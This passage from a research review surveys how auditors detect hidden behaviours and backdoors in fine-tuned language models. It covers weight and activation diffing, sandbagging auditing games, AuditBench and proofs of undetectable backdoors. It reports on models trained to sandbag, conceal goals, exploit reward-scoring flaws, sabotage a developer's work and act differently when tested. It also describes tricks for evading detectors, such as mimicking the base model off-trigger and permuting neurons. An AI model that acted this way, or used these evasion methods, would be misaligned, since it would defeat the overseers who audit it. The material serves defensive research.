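The researchers have not verified that the terms separate behaviour from concealment. AuditBench also suits the method, because each model has one hidden behaviour and all the fine-tuning used LoRA. On another model, trained to exploit 52 different biases, the leading term revealed no biases, and keeping two or three terms revealed three of the 52.

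The ICML paper's other method, adversarial decoding, needs only output probabilities. It amplifies the differences between the logits of the fine-tuned model and a reference model, which brings out words that would otherwise be too unlikely to appear. It performed about as well as SVD.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) applies SVD to the weight differences of commercial models, models with planted backdoors and models that had undergone unlearning. In the commercial models, the leading directions revealed specific fine-tuning topics, including marketing strategies and prompt writing for the image generator Midjourney.

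### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a fine-tuned model and its base. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

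δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

They translated the activation difference δ into words with the logit lens and a related method, and used it as a steering vector. One Qwen model had been fine-tuned only on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. For this model, δ yielded words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it produced a joke about a "cozy cat coffee".

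To measure how informative this was, Minder and colleagues gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and had it describe the fine-tuning of 33 model organisms. With five further prompts to each pair of models, the agent identified at least the broad subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and 30% of descriptions received a grade of at least 4 out of 5 with the activation results, compared with 1% without them.

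These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning and is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical commercial chat model.

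### False alarms and evasion

All fine-tuning changes the weights, so a difference from the base model is not evidence of a problem. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in AI agents, therefore compares a suspect model with a harmless one trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poisoned examples. At both sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base than the harmless model's. Activations clearly separated the poisoned model from the harmless one only at the 8-billion-parameter size. An outside developer rarely has the clean data needed to train such a control.

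*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It uses a refined Jacobian lens to translate the leading directions of the weight difference into words. A word naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This score is useful for comparing methods, but a real auditor would not know in advance which word to look for.

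A simpler method, from *Diff Mining* (2026), lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. It did as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. But both it and the comparison of activations failed when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model to behave like its base model on prompts without the trigger.

The weight-based methods still worked against this but failed against other tricks. For example, reordering the neurons in an MLP block, and the surrounding matrices to match, leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so a developer who suspects deliberate tampering should compare both weights and activations.

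Controls also exposed false detections. One weight-based method ranked the backdoor's trigger near the top for some models, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method had detected text the model learned to recognize, which does not necessarily activate a backdoor.

### When the base model is not public

Comparing weights is easiest for developers who do their own fine-tuning, since they can keep a copy of the original model. It is also possible for many downloaded models, if their makers name the base model and publish it. A LoRA adapter published as a separate file already contains the weight difference.

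Developers can sometimes compare a fine-tuned model with an earlier version than its immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on false facts and compared the results with the pretrained models underlying those chat models. The agent did about as well as when it compared them with the chat models, although the difference now included all the chat training. The test covered only two models and narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually strong traces.

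If no related model is public, the developer cannot usefully subtract weights, because models trained separately have different internal coordinates. Adversarial decoding can still work, with a safety-prompted reference replacing the base model. Limited-parameter fine-tuning needs only comparison models or comparison behaviours. Developers can also use a language model to look for differences between two models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and typically identified more abstract differences.

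Even if a developer has the base model, comparing its weights with those of the later model shows only what changed after pretraining. If pretraining caused a flaw, both models may have it, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's can remove the evidence.

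## White-box and behavioural tests compared on the same models

A fair comparison of white-box and behavioural tests gives testers both kinds of tool and a model with a flaw that the organisers already know. The steering audit of bias had no known right answer, and the comparison of probes with direct questions covered only one property. Auditing games provide better evidence. In these games, one group trains models to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Internal tools were important in one of these games, did worse than prompting in another, and had mixed results in a third.

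### Finding the sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run mainly by AISI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three benign. A blue team of the same size received the weights, the test results and a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

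The blue team then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if the estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one cybersecurity test | 93% | 49% |
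| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team got one of the five right in the first phase and two in the second. After phase one it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. (Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated some figures to meet the thresholds.)

Most of the errors in phase one came from behavioural tests. The team expected a sandbagger's score to rise more than a benign model's when the team changed the system prompt, but benign models often improved just as much, even with irrelevant prompts. The team also found Yew's mistakes suspicious because it expected the models under test to be more capable, although Yew was in effect the same model as the small one the team trusted.

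Behavioural tests had worked better in an easier trial game. With only 40 person-hours, the team identified one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms on three benign models. The success of these tests therefore depends heavily on how carefully someone has hidden the flaw.

Probes were arguably the best method in phase one. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Harmless habits of style triggered them in Baobab and Oak. Maple also looked suspicious when the team compared it with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not when they later used a larger and more varied sample.

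One of the team's checks is easy to copy. They told each model to underperform and tested whether the probe's score rose as the model's accuracy fell. The score did not rise on Oak, so they ignored that probe, and later analysis showed that ignoring it was correct.

### Restoring an ability and detecting sandbagging

In phase two the team trained four of the five models (it had no time for Yew). Each run used a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and the team kept the version that improved most. This fully restored Cedar's performance. The researchers later confirmed that it would have worked on Oak too, but the team ran out of time to try it on the one test where Oak sandbagged. They trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on that test, and lowered their estimate that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, so the extra access led them to abandon a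 correct verdict.

Benign models also improved sometimes. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. Keeping the best of many versions makes such gains more likely. Most models approached 100% on noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating moves it had seen.

A large gain from training can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity test by about 35 points, but hidden ability accounted for only 13 of them. The rest presumably came from learning the task better.

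Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging. A developer who wants to know what a model can do can use the score after training, whatever caused the gain. The gain is much weaker evidence of deliberate underperformance. Models that sandbag for reasons of their own may also be harder to restore than these two, which the red team trained to underperform by default.

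### AuditBench

Human testers can't search the same model twice for a hidden behaviour, because after the first round they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent to look for the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's 56 models. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. The researchers tested 13 configurations, most of which added one more tool, and ran each configuration 16 times on every model. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour.

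The table shows Sheshadri and colleagues' results over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without the chat format, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from a given opening, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
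| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the tool, ran them all and gave the agent the results. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. When this model had to write the user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

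Sheshadri and colleagues classify these three prompting tools as black-box, but many commercial chat services don't give customers this much control over the chat format. A developer with the weights always has that control, and so may benefit from having the weights even without inspecting any internals.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how strongly the researchers had trained it not to confess.

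| The model learned its behaviour from | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents describing it | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Invented documents describing it | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

In the last group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points. Even in the first group, the best prompting tool reached 86.6%, far above the average white-box tool.

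Individual white-box tools could still make a large difference. One model trained on documents argues against AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders added, and 14 with activation oracles added. But it did so in 15 runs with each of two of the scaffolded prompting tools.

AuditBench has no benign models, and a wrong guess does not lower the score if another guess is right. It therefore measures how often a tool misses a flaw, but not how often it raises a false alarm, which was the main problem in the sandbagging game. A tool that made every model look suspicious could do well on AuditBench but badly in the sandbagging game.

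### From a tool's output to a correct answer

Some tools gave useful evidence on their own but didn't help the agent. To measure this, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the agent and asked a judge model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. They call the difference between these results and the agent's success the "tool-to-agent gap".

One cause was that the agent neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported flaws they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. As a result, it scored 11 points lower on the easiest group of models than it did with chat alone.

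The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases it has seen. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. A developer reading a long list of features could easily make the same mistake.

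The gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available. Better tools also help. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new steering method and a new honesty vector on the AuditBench models trained on documents. With these, the agent found 83–91% of the behaviours, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the original honesty vector. This roughly matches the best prompting tool on the same models, so AuditBench's low scores for steering partly reflect the version it used. The new test did not include the harder models trained on conversations.

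### When the model explains itself

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the tool's output automatically, so that the results would not depend on whether it chose to use the tool. They also controlled how much the agent could learn by prompting. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

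The agent saw ten decisions, with or without one extra source of information, and predicted the model's decisions on new cases. The table shows the agent's average accuracy.

| Information given to the agent | Truthful explanations | No trained explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
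| With the best gradient-based method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| With the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

If the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise the gradient-based method helped by 4 to 5 points and the other internal tools barely helped. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can add:

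gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new case, beyond the ten decisions, the explanation and the case itself. If I is 0.02, for example, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool can therefore read a model's internals accurately but add nothing, if its output only repeats what the prompts have already revealed.

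The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, and whether the fact belonged to the hidden rule explained only about 2% of their variation. It explained about 56% of the variation in the gradient-based method's scores, because that method measures how much each part of the input affects the decision. A developer who wants to know which details of an application a model relies on should probably try gradients before a dictionary of features.

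### A hidden goal found with internal tools

An earlier game was more favourable to white-box tools. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the automated system that scored its answers. Of four human teams, the three that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which had neither, did not.

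Anthropic later gave the same game to an investigator agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it settled on an idea too early. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one example, the agent inferred from internal features that the model might recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it.

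These figures come from one target model, which Anthropic also used while developing the agent, so they may be too high for other models. Downstream developers also usually can't search the training data. Another Anthropic agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and produces many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. It found seven of ten behaviours implanted in other test models.

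### Whether the way a flaw was implanted explains the difference

The hidden-goal model had learned about the scoring system's flaws largely from invented documents. White-box tools helped most on AuditBench with models trained this way, so the training method probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The size of that part is unknown because the studies also used different agents and tools, and only one included a data search.

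Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusted so that each version showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens.

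The results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so this variation is unlikely to be due to chance. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training, usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret.

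Quirks were even harder to find when a model had learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time for these models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. If real flaws arise more like the indirectly learned quirks, tests on directly trained models overstate how well white-box tools work.

Implanting a flaw can also make white-box tools look worse, because it may damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those that recovered most of their ability. Some of the logit lens's poor results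 in *Pando* may therefore be due to damaged models.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend preference training, followed by moving the finished model's weights part of the way back to the original's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

A q of 1 keeps the full training, while a smaller value removes some of the implanted behaviour but leaves the model otherwise closer to normal.

Some models built for testing audits barely show the behaviour that auditors are meant to find, so a failed audit of one is weak evidence about the quality of the audit. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller, Qwen-based models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. AuditBench's main results, however, come from Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour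 more than the original model did.

Whether a model hides its behaviour also matters. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that would sabotage Anthropic's work and flagged neither of the two benign ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

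The evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of models in these studies. AuditBench's 56 main models all come from one Llama model, as do both sandbaggers in AISI's game, and all 720 models in *Pando* come from one small Gemma model. AISI's game had only one blue team, so the improvement from one correct verdict to two has almost no statistical weight.

### Behaviours nobody implanted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on odd behaviour that had arisen without deliberate training. Their software looked for unexpected answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks random numbers. The model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers after the software renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed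 that the original names had misled it.

The researchers then showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions for either target model. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change this, and neither did an overnight automated search for better settings.

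The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This is good evidence against using these tools to explain a behaviour that a developer has already noticed, especially since a full investigation by editing prompts costs only $1 to $2. It is weaker evidence against using them to find behaviours that nobody has noticed. The test also allowed tools only to read activations, because steering would have amounted to running an experiment on the model instead of predicting its result.

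### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended rules in every situation. Let θ be a hypothesis about how the model behaves everywhere, and let P_θ(D) be the probability that a test produces the results D if θ is true. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under the test if

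P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D

Suppose model A always refuses to write malware, and model B refuses only when a prompt looks like a test. If every test prompt looks like a test, both models refuse every time, and no analysis of their answers can tell them apart. This argument requires only that a model can detect some signal related to being tested, even an imperfect one, and act on it.

To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro applied ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting model followed the rules perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt signalled one only indirectly.

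The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, and it says nothing about how likely model B is. By Bayes' theorem, results that are equally probable under both hypotheses leave their relative odds unchanged:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

If a developer has good reason to think A is 99 times as likely as B before the test, that ratio is the same afterwards. A passed test also rules out models that misbehave openly. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find failures and set limits on them within the conditions tested. Developers can weaken the argument by testing on copies of real requests, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, but such tests would still miss misbehaviour that depends on a rare trigger.

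Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying alignment requires evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as a model's internals. The weights are sufficient in principle, because they determine how the model responds to every input, but nobody can work through every input. White-box testers take a finite number of measurements, usually on a finite set of prompts, and the definition above still applies if D includes activations and probe scores. Adding these can rule out some hypotheses, but more than one may still fit the evidence.

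### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, even complete access to the weights is not enough to detect a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few digits in it.

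They proved two main results, both of which rest on standard cryptographic assumptions:

- With a method based on digital signatures, the company can put a backdoor in any classifier. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has no practical way of finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof doesn't cover testers who can inspect the weights.
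- For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, the company can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the second kind of result to networks with many layers. The backdoor is a secret change that can be added to any input and leaves the output almost the same, which might let one image pass for another. Every honestly trained network of this type also has pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but finding them would take an impractical amount of computation. The dishonest trainer chooses the random numbers in a way that reveals one such change in advance.

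Honest and dishonest trainers therefore differ mostly in what they know, and the weights of their models are almost indistinguishable. If the first layer reduces n input values to m, the statistical distance between the two kinds of model is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs reduced to 100, this is 0.1. A tester given an honest or a backdoored model with equal probability could then identify it correctly at most 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power, compared with 50% by guessing.

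Ordinary language models don't meet the conditions of this proof. The first layer has to be a random matrix that training never changes, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does cover language models, but only if honest training also ends with a step that obfuscates the model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this construction as far from practical. So it remains unproven that someone could hide a backdoor this well in the kind of language model developers download. The proofs also concern deliberate attacks, so they give no reason to think an accidental flaw would be equally well hidden.

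Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company followed the training method, but it is too late for this if someone else has already trained the model. A developer could train the model further, though backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a backdoor if the developer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. If those changes are large, the noise needed to block them may make the model useless.
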